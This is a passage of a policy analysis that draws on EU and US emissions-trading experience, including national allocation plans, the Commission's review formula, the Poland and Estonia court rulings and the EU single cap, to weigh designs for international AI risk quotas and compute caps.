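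Böhringer and Rosendahl (2009) conclude in *Strategic partitioning of emission allowances under the EU Emission Trading Scheme* that the actual division of allowances was far from both the cheapest one and the one governments would choose to influence the allowance price. They take this as a sign of strong political forces. They give good evidence that price manipulation was not the main explanation, but weaker evidence of what was. Industrial lobbying could explain the division, and so could poor information about the cost of cutting emissions from cars and homes.

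They also found, less reassuringly, that a government that waited until the others had fixed their plans could noticeably move the market price by choosing its own division. Poland alone could have lowered the price from 9.51 to about 6.40 euros, and France could have raised it to about 11. This suggests that national plans for AI quotas should have a common deadline, although that is an inference from a carbon market.

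### Political pressure after the agreement

A government may sincerely support a limit when it signs a treaty but find it hard to keep once a developer threatens to move abroad or an election approaches. *Environmental policy in the presence of bias and uncertainty* (Arvaniti and Jaakkola, 2025) studies states that expect this and try to bind themselves in advance.

In the model, states agree on an emissions limit and then decide how much to invest in clean energy. After the agreement, each government learns how much it values economic output compared with a clean environment, a number φ that only it knows. It also then comes under political pressure and counts only a fraction β of the local damage from emissions. If β is 0.8, it ignores a fifth of that damage.

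A strict rule would stop governments from giving in to pressure, but it would also bind those with a real need for more emissions. The others cannot tell the two apart because φ is private. Arvaniti and Jaakkola's solution is a minimum level of investment. Governments with φ below some cut-off φ* would invest more than the minimum anyway and remain free to choose. Those above it must invest the minimum. If each state sets its own rule, the best cut-off satisfies

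(average φ among governments above the cut-off) / φ* = 1/β

Suppose φ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The best cut-off is then 1.5β/(2 − β), with these results:

| β | Cut-off φ* | Governments bound by the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | None |
| 0.8 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | All |

Moderate political pressure justifies binding half of the governments, and strong pressure justifies binding all of them. When states write the rule together, they also consider its effect on allowance prices and on payments between countries. This can make the best rule stricter or looser, and Arvaniti and Jaakkola have no general answer about which. Even if the states also choose the emissions limit together, private information keeps them from choosing the ideal one.

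The AI model can include the same kind of pressure if each state counts only a fraction β of the harm to its own people. Each state then chooses q*(2 − βs). With β at 0.8, the total rises from 168 to 174.4. The increase is small because the states were already ignoring most of the worldwide harm before any lobbying. Ending the lobbying would therefore reduce the inflation, but most of it would remain.

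A minimum safety requirement for developers would be the closest AI equivalent of the investment rule. It would bind the governments most inclined to be lenient and leave the others free to do more. But Arvaniti and Jaakkola assume that no state would leave the EU over climate policy, and it would be unsafe to assume the same of an AI treaty. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, and the governments under the most pressure would have the strongest reason to withdraw.

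## Checking national quotas from above

For the EU's second trading period, from 2008 to 2012, member states again wrote their own allocation plans, which the European Commission could reject. As proposed, the plans would have let the covered plants emit about 5 percent more than their verified 2005 level, even though the Kyoto limits applied in those years. The Commission lowered the totals in 23 of the 27 plans.

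Most of the over-allocation was in the newer member states. Rogge, Schleich and Betz (2006), in *An Early Assessment of National Allocation Plans for Phase 2*, compared 18 plans, two of them still drafts, with projected emissions for 2010. The older members intended to issue allowances for about 10 percent less than their plants were likely to emit, and the newer ones for over 20 percent more. The 18 totals together were about 3 percent below 2005 emissions, but the sample left out nine states, including the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria.

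As in the first period, the Kyoto targets did little to restrain the newer states. Poland's emissions in 2004 were about 147 million tonnes below its yearly limit, according to Rogge and colleagues' figures. If the Commission had checked only whether each state would meet its Kyoto target, it would have missed most of the problem.

### The Commission's formula

In the first period, the Commission had judged the plans largely on figures that governments had supplied or helped to prepare. By late 2006 it had independently verified emissions for 2005, the same data that had exposed the first-period surplus. The European Commission's *On the assessment of national allocation plans* (2006) used them in a formula that applied to every state:

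maximum yearly total = (E × G × C) + A

- E is the covered plants' verified emissions in 2005, with estimates for plants that had no verified report.
- G is expected economic growth from 2005 to 2010.
- C is the expected change in emissions per unit of output over the same years.
- A is the emissions of combustion plants that the market had not covered before.

Suppose a state's plants emitted 100 million tonnes in 2005. The Commission expects the state's economy to grow by 20 percent and its emissions per unit of output to fall by 15 percent, and newly covered plants add 3 million tonnes. The state may then issue at most 100 × 1.2 × 0.85 + 3, or 105 million allowances a year. If its government forecasts growth of 30 percent, the limit is still 105 million, because the Commission takes both rates from its own forecasts and a single set of EU-wide energy projections. Under this formula, states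 could no longer raise their totals by forecasting faster growth.

The formula instead left much to the Commission's judgement. The Commission's energy projections already included a carbon price, but it assumed emissions per unit of output would fall by a further 0.5 percent a year, citing fuel costs, government policies and public opinion. Over five years this comes to 2.5 percent, or about 50 million tonnes a year across the EU. Without that assumption, the state in the example could have issued 108 million allowances.

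An error in a shared forecast can also affect every state's total in the same direction, whereas some errors may cancel out when 27 governments make their own forecasts. The Commission chose its growth figures in 2006 and could not know that a severe recession would begin two years later.

A separate test covered states that were still above their Kyoto targets. If such a state planned to close the gap by buying foreign credits but had no programme, contracts or budget for this, the Commission reduced its total by

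unsupported purchases × covered plants' share of national emissions

For a country with 10 million tonnes of unsupported purchases and half of its emissions in the market, the reduction was 5 million tonnes. The Commission treated doubtful domestic policies and optimistic forecasts of transport emissions the same way. This made it harder for a government to give its industry extra allowances on only a promise that someone else would make up for them.

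The review also covered how governments allocated allowances to individual plants. *Implications of announced phase II national allocation plans for the EU ETS* (Neuhoff, Åhman and colleagues, 2006) reports that the Commission refused to accept Germany's 14-year guarantee of free allowances for new plants. The Commission also barred governments from adjusting a plant's allocation once the period had begun, except when the plant closed or a new one drew on the reserve. Without this rule, a plant that cut its emissions might have lost the allowances it had saved.

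### How large the cuts were

The European Commission's *Emissions trading* (2007) reports an EU-wide cap of 2.08 billion allowances a year after the last decisions in October 2007. In the first period, which covered two fewer states, the average was close to 2.2 billion. By the Commission's figures, the new cap was more than 10 percent below what governments had proposed.

The ifo Institute, a German economic research centre, lists the cuts state by state. The Commission accepted the totals of Denmark, France, Slovenia and Britain, and cut eleven others by less than 10 percent. It cut the remaining twelve by:

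- 55.5 percent for Latvia, 47.8 for Estonia and 47 for Lithuania
- 37.4 percent for Bulgaria, 37 for Luxembourg and 29 for Malta
- 26.7 percent for Poland, 25.2 for Slovakia, 23 for Cyprus and 20.7 for Romania
- 14.8 percent for the Czech Republic and 12.4 for Hungary

In tonnes, Poland's cut was much larger than those of the Baltic states. The table shows millions of allowances a year. The proposed totals for Romania, Bulgaria and Estonia were calculated from the percentages.

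| State | Proposed | Accepted by the Commission | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 284.6 | 208.5 | 76.1 |
| Romania | 95.7 | 75.9 | 19.8 |
| Bulgaria | 67.6 | 42.3 | 25.3 |
| Estonia | 24.3 | 12.7 | 11.6 |

If the total reduction was about 230 million allowances, these four states account for more than half of it.

The Commission measured each plan against a forecast of its own, so a large cut does not prove that a government inflated its total on purpose. But the verified data support the Commission in some cases. Lithuania's plants left almost half of their allowances unused in 2005 and 2006, so a 47 percent cut was not very harsh.

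### Poland and Estonia go to court

Seven of the twelve states with the largest cuts sued: Poland, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Estonia, Slovakia, Latvia and Hungary. The court ruled first on the Polish and Estonian cases, T-183/07 and T-263/07.

Poland had submitted its plan on 30 June 2006 without the tables of past emissions and forecasts, and without a final list of plants. The Commission asked for the missing information in August, but Poland did not reply until 29 December. In March 2007 the Commission decided that 76.1 million of the 284.6 million allowances Poland proposed per year broke the Directive's criteria, and capped Poland at 208.5 million.

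The EU's General Court annulled both decisions on 23 September 2009. The Commission appealed to the EU's highest court, in cases C-504/09 P and C-505/09 P, and lost again in March 2012. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 29 March 2012* (2012) gives the reasoning in the Polish case.

Because the Directive left the totals to the states, the Court read the Commission's right to reject plans as only a power to review their legality. The Commission had exceeded that power by replacing Poland's data with its own and by setting a binding ceiling.

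The Commission argued that equal treatment required it to judge all the plans with the same method and the same up-to-date data, because states that chose their own data would end up with unequal limits. It also argued that the market could reduce emissions only if allowances were scarce. Poland replied that the Directive was meant to fulfil the Kyoto commitments with as little economic damage as possible, and that a state well within its target should not have to cut further.

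The Court held that the Directive's text left this power with the states, and that neither equal treatment nor the Directive's aim could give it to the Commission. The Court did not deny that the Commission's approach might work better, but the Directive allowed states to use different data and methods.

The Commission could still build its own model and compare each plan with the result. If the comparison raised doubts, it could question the government and then show why the government's figures failed a particular criterion. When rejecting a plan, it could also say which changes it would accept, as long as any figure it gave was not binding.

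Courthouse News reports that in Estonia's case, the General Court also found that the Commission had broken the principle of sound administration. Companies had less success than governments. According to edie's *Court rejects cement producer complaints*, cement makers challenged the Polish cut, but the Commission objected that its decision was addressed to Poland and did not concern them directly.

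### What happened to the two plans

The 2009 court rulings in favour of Poland and Estonia did not give them the totals they had asked for. The European Commission then announced that it would have to make new decisions on both plans, and that neither country could issue additional allowances until then. Under the Directive, a state whose plan had been rejected could finalise its allocation only after the Commission accepted its amendments.

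Allowance prices fell after the rulings, according to Mondaq's *EU Court Annuls Commission's Decision on Poland and Estonia NAPs*, so some traders may have expected a larger supply. But on 11 December 2009 the Commission rejected Poland's original plan a second time. EUbusiness reports that the two sides then reached an agreement while the appeal was still pending. The Commission described the agreement as mutually satisfactory and said it protected the market's environmental integrity.

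The timing also helped the Commission. The first ruling came 21 months into a five-year period, and the final one nine months before its end. A government that held out for its original total would have spent most of the period without the extra allowances.

The cases suggest that an AI treaty should state the reviewer's powers in full. The problem would probably be worse for AI than for carbon, though this is an inference. Suppose state X scores its developers at 50 units of risk and the global body scores them at 100. With so little data, both estimates might be defensible. If the body could only review legality, it would have to prove that X's score broke the rules, and it would often fail. The treaty could avoid this by making the higher estimate count until X disproved it.

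The treaty should also specify what happens when a plan arrives incomplete. In the Polish case, the General Court held that the Commission's three-month review period began when the incomplete plan arrived, although the Commission's objections suspended that period. A reviewer that waited for the missing data without objecting could have run out of time.

### The American programme that set the budgets first

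The EU had an alternative model in an emissions market in the northeastern United States. A year before the Directive, Boemare and Quirion (2002), in *Implementing GHG Trading in Europe*, urged the Commission to pay close attention to this market, the only example they knew of that combined federal and state control.

That market limited nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which help form smog in summer sunlight and drift across state borders. The northeastern states had agreed on it among themselves, and between 1999 and 2002 their plants emitted about 60 percent less than in 1990. But much of their smog came from states farther west and south that had not joined.

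The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore built a larger version, the NOx Budget Trading Program. Napolitano, Stevens and colleagues (2007), in *The NOx Budget Trading Program*, describe how it worked:

1. EPA calculated a budget for the whole region and divided it among the states.
2. Each state decided which plants would have to cut their emissions, and could allocate allowances to them as it liked.
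3. Every plant in the market measured its emissions under the same rules, which states could not change.
4. At the end of each summer, every plant had to hold enough allowances to cover what it had emitted.

EPA based the state budgets on what available technology could achieve. For power stations, it assumed an average of 0.15 pounds of NOx per million British thermal units of fuel. If a state's power stations burned 400 trillion British thermal units in a summer, that part of its budget came to 60 million pounds, or 30,000 US tons. A state could dispute how much fuel its plants would need, but it could not raise its budget by assuming that they would emit more NOx per unit of fuel.

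States still had plenty to decide. Nearly all of them reserved allowances for new plants, about six rewarded energy efficiency or renewable energy, and Kentucky and Virginia auctioned a small portion of their allowances. A state could also add other kinds of plants, such as cement kilns, but it usually had to include every plant of that kind so that emissions would not move to those outside the market. Judging from the carbon and NOx markets, an AI treaty would need a similar rule, because if a country gave quotas to only some of its developers, risky work might move to the others.

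By 2006, summer emissions had fallen by about 730,000 tons, or 60 percent. This is an impressive result, though Napolitano and colleagues worked for EPA. It does not prove that setting the budgets first caused the reduction, because the plants also had to obey several other pollution laws. But setting them first did remove the easiest way for a state to be generous, because extra allowances for one plant had to come from another in the same state or from a plant willing to sell.

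Several states and other organisations sued to overturn EPA's rule. The litigation delayed the start for most states from May 2003 to May 2004, and a court decision reduced the number of states covered from 22 to 20. But the court upheld EPA's authority to set up such a market. EPA mostly won and the Commission lost, most likely because EPA had legal authority to limit pollution that crossed state borders, while the Directive had explicitly left the totals to the member states.

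Some of the features that gave states more flexibility caused problems. New plants received allowances based on projected emissions, and the state later took back those they had not needed, which left some plants short. The rules for these reserves for new plants differed in every state, and EPA had to track them all. Napolitano and colleagues concluded that a simple programme is better than a complex one.

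### Could the EU have copied it?

Oates (2005), in *What Is the EU Emissions Trading System?*, explains the difference in terms of supply and demand. The EU decided which industries had to take part, which set the demand for allowances, but the member states decided the supply. He suggested that the EU could take control of the supply by fixing the fraction of each state's Kyoto amount that went into the market. If Aᵢ is state i's Kyoto amount and fᵢ is the fraction, the total would be

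cap = f₁A₁ + f₂A₂ + … + f₂₅A₂₅

States would still distribute the allowances among their own plants, as they did in the NOx programme.

Oates did not think this was clearly better. Suppose country A can meet its Kyoto target most cheaply by putting half of its amount into the market, and country B by putting in three-quarters. If the EU made every country put in half, B's industries would face expensive cuts while its households and drivers did very little. The EU could set a different fraction for each country, but it would need to know a lot about each country's costs. Leaving the choice to governments does not guarantee the cheapest result either, because plants trade across borders after the governments have decided.

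For an AI budget, Oates's proposal would mean fixing how much of X's 50 units could go to companies and how much to its military laboratory. The difficulty would be similar, though this is an inference. Using the same 80 to 20 split for every state would waste units in a state with no military AI programme and leave too few military units in a state with a large one.

Kruger, Oates and Pizer (2007), in *Decentralization in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme and Lessons for Global Policy*, use the EU's experience to ask how well a market spread over many governments can control costs, treat countries fairly and secure compliance. EU states handled verification and enforcement as well as allocation. Kruger and colleagues argue that this experience highlights the challenges facing a global system. Such a system would probably be at least as decentralised as the EU's, but it would not have the Commission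 or the EU's courts to support it.

### What a reviewer would need from the major powers

European and American experience suggests that an effective review needs four things: a total fixed in advance, common data, a default for rejected plans and a penalty for exceeding the limit. Applying these conditions to AI is an inference, and some would be much easier to meet than others.

A fixed total is the most realistic option. The EPA started from a regional budget, whereas the EU's cap for 2008 to 2012 became final only about two months before the period began. X, Y and Z could negotiate the AI budget and their shares together, so each would know its share before signing. The likely drawback is a generous budget, though that would probably still be better than an open total.

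Common data would be harder to get. The Commission's formula worked because every covered plant had to report its emissions and have them independently verified. Major powers might accept a common method for scoring AI risk, and perhaps a common reporting format. They would be much less willing to let outsiders check the scores, especially for systems with military uses. Without such checks, the reviewer would apply a common formula to numbers that each government had chosen.

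The Commission had much of its influence because a state could not issue the allowances it wanted if its plan was rejected. No major power is likely to agree that all its AI developers must stop work until a global body approves its plan, but it might accept that last year's quotas stay in force until then. If X had 50 units and the body refused its request for 60, X would keep its 50 and have a reason to negotiate. The treaty would have to list the starting quotas for the first year.

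Even this default would be weaker than the EU's. Power companies wanted allowances that the whole European market would accept, so a government gained little by issuing unrecognised ones. But an AI developer can train a model without any allowance unless its own government prevents it.

Of these conditions, major powers are least likely to accept the penalty. The NOx programme could penalise individual plants, which had no way to leave it. A global AI body would usually have to penalise states, which could withdraw. If X exceeded its share of 50 units by 10, Kyoto's penalty would leave it with 37 the next year. A government that could not keep its developers within 50 units would be under great pressure to withdraw rather than accept 37.

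Other states could respond by raising their own quotas, but that would add to the risk the budget was meant to limit. Trade restrictions would avoid this, and a ban on selling advanced chips to X could even slow its developers. But the restrictions would also hurt Y and Z, and would work only if the countries that X depended on joined in. Poland disputed the Commission's figures in court for almost five years but stayed in the carbon market because leaving would have meant breaking with the EU itself. An AI treaty would need to offer its members something they were equally reluctant to lose, such as access to each other's chips and customers.

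## Allocating directly to developers

A global body that allocates directly to developers does not have to review national plans or dispute government forecasts. No such body exists for AI, so the design below is inferred mostly from the carbon rules the EU adopted after it abandoned national allocation plans.

### How the body would issue quotas

A year under direct allocation could work like this:

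1. The body sets B, the total risk for the year.
2. It measures each developer's recent activity, for example the computing power the developer used to train and run its models.
3. It divides B among the developers by a published rule, perhaps after setting aside a few units for newcomers.
4. It scores each developer's risk with the same method and publishes the result.
5. At the end of the year, it compares each developer's risk with the units that developer holds. A developer that has exceeded its quota loses units the next year, and one that does so repeatedly loses its quota altogether.

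The simplest rule gives each developer the same share of the budget as its share of total activity. If aⱼ is the activity of developer j, then

quota of j = B × aⱼ / (sum of all developers' activity)

Two developers of the same size get the same quota under this rule, so the safer one has units to spare.

The table applies the rule to the earlier example with B at 100 units. The activity and risk figures are invented, and the third column repeats the quotas that states X, Y and Z gave their developers under two-level allocation.

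| Developer | Activity | Quota from its state | Quota under the common rule | Scored risk | Spare units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 60 | 25 | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| X2 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| X3 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Y1 | 50 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Y2 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Z1 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 | 112 | −12 |

Together, the developers must cut their risk by 12 units. X1 could buy the 6 spare units from X2 and Z1, but it would still have to cut 4 units itself.

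The national totals happen to be the same as before, at 50, 35 and 15, yet each state has lost something. X can no longer give its small developer X3 twice as many units as the rule allows, or help X1 by taking units from X2. Y's own plan gave Y2 exactly the 15 units it needed, but under the common rule Y2 must cut its risk by a third or buy units. Z has only one developer, so it had nothing to divide, but its government could have sold the 3 spare units and kept the money, whereas now Z1 sells them.

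The states also lose control of their totals. Suppose Z1 doubles its activity the next year and nobody else changes anything. Z's total rises from 15 to about 26 units, while X's falls from 50 to 43.5 and Y's from 35 to 30.4.

The rule is flawed because it rewards developers for doing more. If X1 alone increased its activity from 60 to 70, its quota would rise from 30 to 33.3 units. The body could instead base quotas on activity from before the treaty, but then a new developer would get only what the body had set aside.

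Withdrawing units is easier to write into the rules than to carry out. If X1 creates 34 units of risk with a quota of 30, a penalty like Kyoto's would deduct the 4 excess units plus 30 percent, or 5.2 units, from its quota the following year. Unlike Canada, which left Kyoto, X1 cannot leave a treaty. But if it keeps training anyway, only X's police can enter its data centres.

### The EU's single cap

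The EU replaced the national plans with a single cap from 2013, under Directive 2009/29/EC. Löfgren, Burtraw and colleagues (2015), in *Architecture of the EU Emissions Trading System in Phase 3*, explain how the European Commission calculated it. The Commission took the average number of allowances issued each year from 2008 to 2012, adjusted it for plants joining or leaving the market, and reduced it by 1.74 percent of that starting amount each year after 2010. In millions of allowances, their figures imply

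cap in year t = 2,199 − 38.3 × (t − 2010)

which gives 2,084 million for 2013 and 1,816 million for 2020. No government could change these numbers by submitting a different forecast.

However, the starting amount came from the national plans. If governments had issued 10 million more allowances a year from 2008 to 2012, the formula would have added about 71 million to the caps for 2013 to 2020. The Commission's cuts to the second-period plans therefore also lowered the caps after the plans ended. This suggests that if an AI body based its first budget on the risk governments already permitted, any overly generous limits would carry over into the new system.

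The Directive also made auctions the default way to allocate allowances. Before 2013, governments had given firms about 97 percent of them free. In 2013, 52 percent were auctioned, and power stations, with some exceptions, had to buy all of theirs. Governments ran the auctions and kept the money, which came to about €4.8 billion in 2013.

Governments probably found it easier to give up the power to favour firms because they gained revenue that had previously gone to those firms as windfall profits.

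#### Free allowances by one formula

Factories still received free allowances, but under the same formula in every country:

allowances = benchmark × past output × leakage factor × correction factor

The benchmark is an amount of emissions per tonne of product. The Commission set 52 benchmarks, starting from the average performance of the cleanest 10 percent of plants in 2007 and 2008. A plant's fuel, technology, size and location make no difference to its benchmark.

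The leakage factor is 1 for industries that the Commission lists as at risk of moving abroad to escape the carbon price, a problem known as carbon leakage. For other industries it was 0.8 in 2013 and fell to 0.3 by 2020. The correction factor reduces every factory's allocation by the same proportion if the claims add up to more than the maximum for industry.

Suppose a product has a benchmark of 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product, and a plant used to make 1 million tonnes of it a year. If the industry is on the list, the plant receives 800,000 allowances before any correction. If not, it receives 640,000 in 2013 and 240,000 in 2020. If the plant emits 1 tonne per tonne of product, it must buy the rest of the allowances it needs.

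The first plans treated competing steelmakers unequally. The formula addresses this by giving steelworks with the same past output the same number of allowances, whichever country they are in.

A benchmark is much harder to define for AI than for steel. Tonnes of steel are comparable, but an hour of computing can train a harmless translation model or a system that helps an attacker. There may also be too few developers to base a benchmark on the safest tenth, since a tenth of six developers is less than one company.

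### Where national favour survived

The single cap left governments with fewer ways to help their own industries, but it did not remove them all.

Power stations in ten countries could still receive free allowances if the national grid had poor connections abroad or electricity depended heavily on one fossil fuel. All ten were among the twelve states whose totals the Commission had cut most in the previous period. Eight used the exception: Bulgaria, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Lithuania, Poland and Romania. They gave their power stations 133 million free allowances in 2013, and the maximum they could give was to fall to zero by 2020.

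This exception was much less harmful than a generous national plan. The free allowances came out of the amount the same government could have auctioned, so the EU's cap did not change and other countries lost nothing. The Directive also called for investment in modern power generation worth at least as much as the allowances.

**Aid for electricity costs** was another route. Governments could compensate large electricity users when power stations passed the carbon price on to them. Löfgren and colleagues found no evidence that states had used this aid strategically to support domestic industry, though it could easily become a subsidy for favoured firms.

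**The leakage list** moved the argument over free allowances to the EU level. By 2020 a listed plant could receive more than three times as many free allowances as an identical unlisted one, so every industry had a strong reason to seek a place on the list. The Commission chose industries based on their extra costs from carbon pricing and their exposure to foreign trade. A government could no longer favour its own steelmaker alone, but it could join others in pressing for generous treatment of all European steelmakers.

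An AI body would probably face the same three kinds of pressure. X could ask for an exception for X1, pay for the units X1 needs to buy, or support a category of "strategically important" developers that includes X1. The EU's experience suggests that the first two are tolerable if the state bears the cost and the total stays fixed. The third is more worrying because it influences the rule itself.

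### Why a surplus still built up

Central allocation did not prevent a surplus larger than any in the first period. The table shows figures from Löfgren and colleagues, in millions. Supply includes foreign credits, which firms could use instead of allowances.

| Year | Supply | Of which foreign credits | Emissions | Accumulated surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,095 | 84 | 2,120 | −25 |
| 2009 | 2,130 | 81 | 1,880 | 225 |
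| 2010 | 2,218 | 137 | 1,939 | 504 |
| 2011 | 2,355 | 254 | 1,904 | 955 |
| 2012 | 2,753 | 493 | 1,867 | 1,841 |
| 2013 | 2,151 | 133 | 1,908 | 2,084 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the surplus at the end of 2013 had built up before the single cap began. Firms could save allowances from 2008 onwards, so unused ones carried over into the new system. Foreign credits accounted for more than half of the total. Most of the rest came from the recession, which cut production and emissions, and from national policies that promoted renewable energy and efficiency.

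The single cap then made the surplus slightly worse. Plants emitted 1,908 million tonnes in 2013 against a cap of 2,084 million, because the formula did not account for the recession. This had little to do with favouritism, since the EU had fixed the cap years ahead and had no quick way to change it.

The EU eventually postponed the auction of 900 million allowances. In 2014, the first year of the postponement, it held back 400 million and the accumulated surplus fell by 250 million. The surplus would otherwise have grown by 150 million. The EU also created a reserve that has operated since 2019. It withdraws allowances when too many are in circulation and releases 100 million when fewer than 400 million are in circulation.

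An AI budget would need a faster version of this, though that is an inference. If better safety methods halved every developer's risk, a budget of 100 units would let developers double their activity or relax their precautions. The body should therefore be able to lower B during the year. It should also be very careful about accepting anything like a foreign credit, because a developer that earned extra units by paying for safety research elsewhere would add a real risk in exchange for a reduction that nobody could measure well.

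### A global body that contracts with firms

The International Seabed Authority is probably the closest existing model for direct allocation by a global body. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put it in charge of mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. A company that wants to explore there signs a contract with the Authority for a defined area. The Authority can suspend or end the contract after serious and persistent violations.

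Even so, a private company needs a sponsoring state. The sponsor must be a party to the Convention, and the company must have the sponsor's nationality or be controlled by the sponsor or its citizens. The sponsor must also adopt laws that make the company keep to its contract. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the tribunal that interprets the Convention, advised that rich and poor sponsors have the same basic duties. If those duties differed, companies could look for whichever country supervised them least.

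An AI developer might do the same. If the treaty let Z sponsor X1 and Z had weak regulators, X1 could set up a subsidiary in Z. The Chamber's answer would apply fairly well here too, because a single rule for quotas is of little use if sponsors can enforce it to different standards.

#### What happened when a home state backed its firm

The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, held exploration rights through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. It could not begin commercial mining because the Authority's members had not agreed on the rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. A few days later, the company's American subsidiary applied for a permit to mine areas of the Pacific that overlapped with those under contract to the Authority.

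The United States has never ratified the Convention and does not accept that it needs the Authority's permission. The Authority's secretary-general objected that no state could authorise such mining alone. In July 2025 the Authority's Council asked its legal and technical experts to examine whether contractors were meeting their obligations.

The Authority could end the subsidiaries' contracts, but that threat is much weaker when a powerful government is offering the company another permit. The Authority's member states could refuse to process or buy the minerals, but the Authority would depend on them to act.

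This case shows that a contract between a firm and a global body offers little protection when a powerful non-member is willing to host the firm. It is only one case, and the country involved never joined, so it doesn't show how a member would behave. The AI case looks harder because X1's data centres are on X's territory, whereas the deep seabed belongs to no state, which gives the Authority at least a legal claim to control it.

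#### Foreign airlines in the EU market

The EU faced a similar problem in 2012, when it extended its carbon market to flights into and out of Europe. The scheme would have required American and Chinese airlines to hold allowances under European rules. China barred its airlines from taking part without government permission, and the US Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary forbid American airlines from complying.

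The EU then limited the scheme to flights within Europe. According to Löfgren and colleagues, this change and an exemption for small operators cut aviation allowances from about 210 million to 38 million a year.

The EU had a sound environmental argument and could fine airlines that landed at its airports, but it still backed down once the airlines' governments objected. I would give this case more weight than seabed mining because it involved quotas for foreign firms and a regulator with some power over them.

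### At which level AI proposals bind

Most detailed proposals for AI treaties place the legal duty on states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) does so most explicitly. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, not firms or AI projects, by checking whether each state's AI rules met international standards, much as existing organisations do for aviation, shipping and money laundering.

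Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those states. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major powers could start the organisation and use this trade pressure to draw in others. Their proposal excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

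Certification would not create a risk budget, because it depends on the quality of a state's rules and does not limit total risk. A state could be certified whether it had six careful developers or sixty. But the trade ban could help enforce a budget if states lost their certificates when their developers exceeded their quotas.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) ranks this kind of monitoring as more intrusive than self-reporting by states but less intrusive than international inspections of large data centres. Direct allocation is probably near the intrusive end of that range, because a body cannot score a developer without detailed information about its systems.

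#### Uniform limits that states enforce

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty that would ban any AI system trained with more than 10^24 computing operations and require states to regulate developers of systems above 10^21. The limits would apply to civilian and military systems, and states would review the ban's threshold at least once a year. Each state would enforce the limits at home until negotiators agreed on an international agency.

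*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same upper limit but supervises individual developers much more closely. States must prohibit training above 10^24 operations and report any training run above 10^22 before it begins. A run between the two limits needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, and either can refuse. The developer must give an international technical body supervised access to all its training code and data, and the body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

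The duty formally rests with the state, but international inspectors decide what a particular developer may do. This comes close to direct allocation without using quotas.

Neither draft limits the number of permitted runs, so any number of runs just below 10^24 operations would be legal. A uniform limit therefore has the same weakness as a 1 percent cap on each company: the total grows with the number of developers. This weakness matters more if many smaller risks add up, as a risk budget assumes, than if the main danger comes from a single very capable system, as Scher and colleagues fear.

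#### Allowances for companies

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, come closest to the mechanics of direct allocation. A governing body would give tradable allowances straight to companies with

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the amount of computing a company uses, and the benchmark is the power needed per operation. The governing body sets an assistance factor for each company, above 1 to discourage it from moving abroad or below 1 to penalise it. Bornstein and Bedi want to save energy and help smaller companies compete, not prevent catastrophes. Their scheme covers running models for customers but not training them, and they don't specify whether the governing body would be national or global.

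In their model, a company gains performance from computing but pays a for each operation. A number k describes how quickly more computing improves performance. The company uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations. With an allowance price of b per operation, it uses only

(k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If k is 1 and both prices are 0.01, computing falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

This formula does not include the number of free allowances. As with free carbon allowances for steelmakers, a generous assistance factor would make a favoured company richer but would not change how much computing it used.

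This depends on companies treating their allowances as fixed. Under Bornstein and Bedi's allocation rule, companies that use more computing now receive more allowances later, which gives them a reason to use more. The rule also doesn't cap the total, because if every company doubled its computing, the body would issue twice as many allowances. The EU's correction factor solves this second problem by shrinking every allocation so the total fits a fixed maximum. Any risk budget that copied the rule would need the same step.

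### How strong is the case for going straight to developers?

Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, as Miotti (2025) notes in *Taking control*, and this is the best practical argument for direct allocation. A global body could study six developers in much more detail than European officials could study thousands of boilers and kilns. The main argument for leaving allocation to national governments is that they know their own firms better, so that argument is weaker here.

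Miotti warns that these conditions may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years. Many more organisations could afford that, so a body designed for six developers might soon have to deal with sixty.

A single rule is also easier to defend than several national ones, because X cannot hide a favour to X1 in a growth forecast and Y can check the calculation for every developer.

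#### Would states agree to it?

The biggest obstacle to direct allocation is getting states to consent. Under two-level allocation, X knows its share when it signs the treaty. Under direct allocation, it would sign without knowing how many units its developers would have in five years, and they could lose some to Z1 as Z1 grew. The airline dispute suggests that major powers would resist direct allocation even if the rule treated everyone equally.

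One reply is that states could keep a veto. Scher and colleagues propose giving the United States and China a veto over the technical body's decisions and over each large training run. But a veto could turn a safety decision into a bargaining tool, because China could refuse an American run until the United States approved a Chinese one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

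A more promising reply is to pay X to give up its power to allocate. In the earlier model, the last unit of the budget was worth $10 million to developers. If all 100 units sold at that price, the auctions would raise $1 billion a year, and X could receive half. This would copy the EU's bargain, but $500 million a year is probably far too little for a government that sees AI as a military advantage.

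#### Secrecy

A global body would learn a lot about each developer's methods, and a rival state might learn about them too. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors review code at the training facility, log their access, and forbid them to remove storage devices. They still list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Logging helps prevent careless copying, but expert inspectors could remember ideas they saw in the code.

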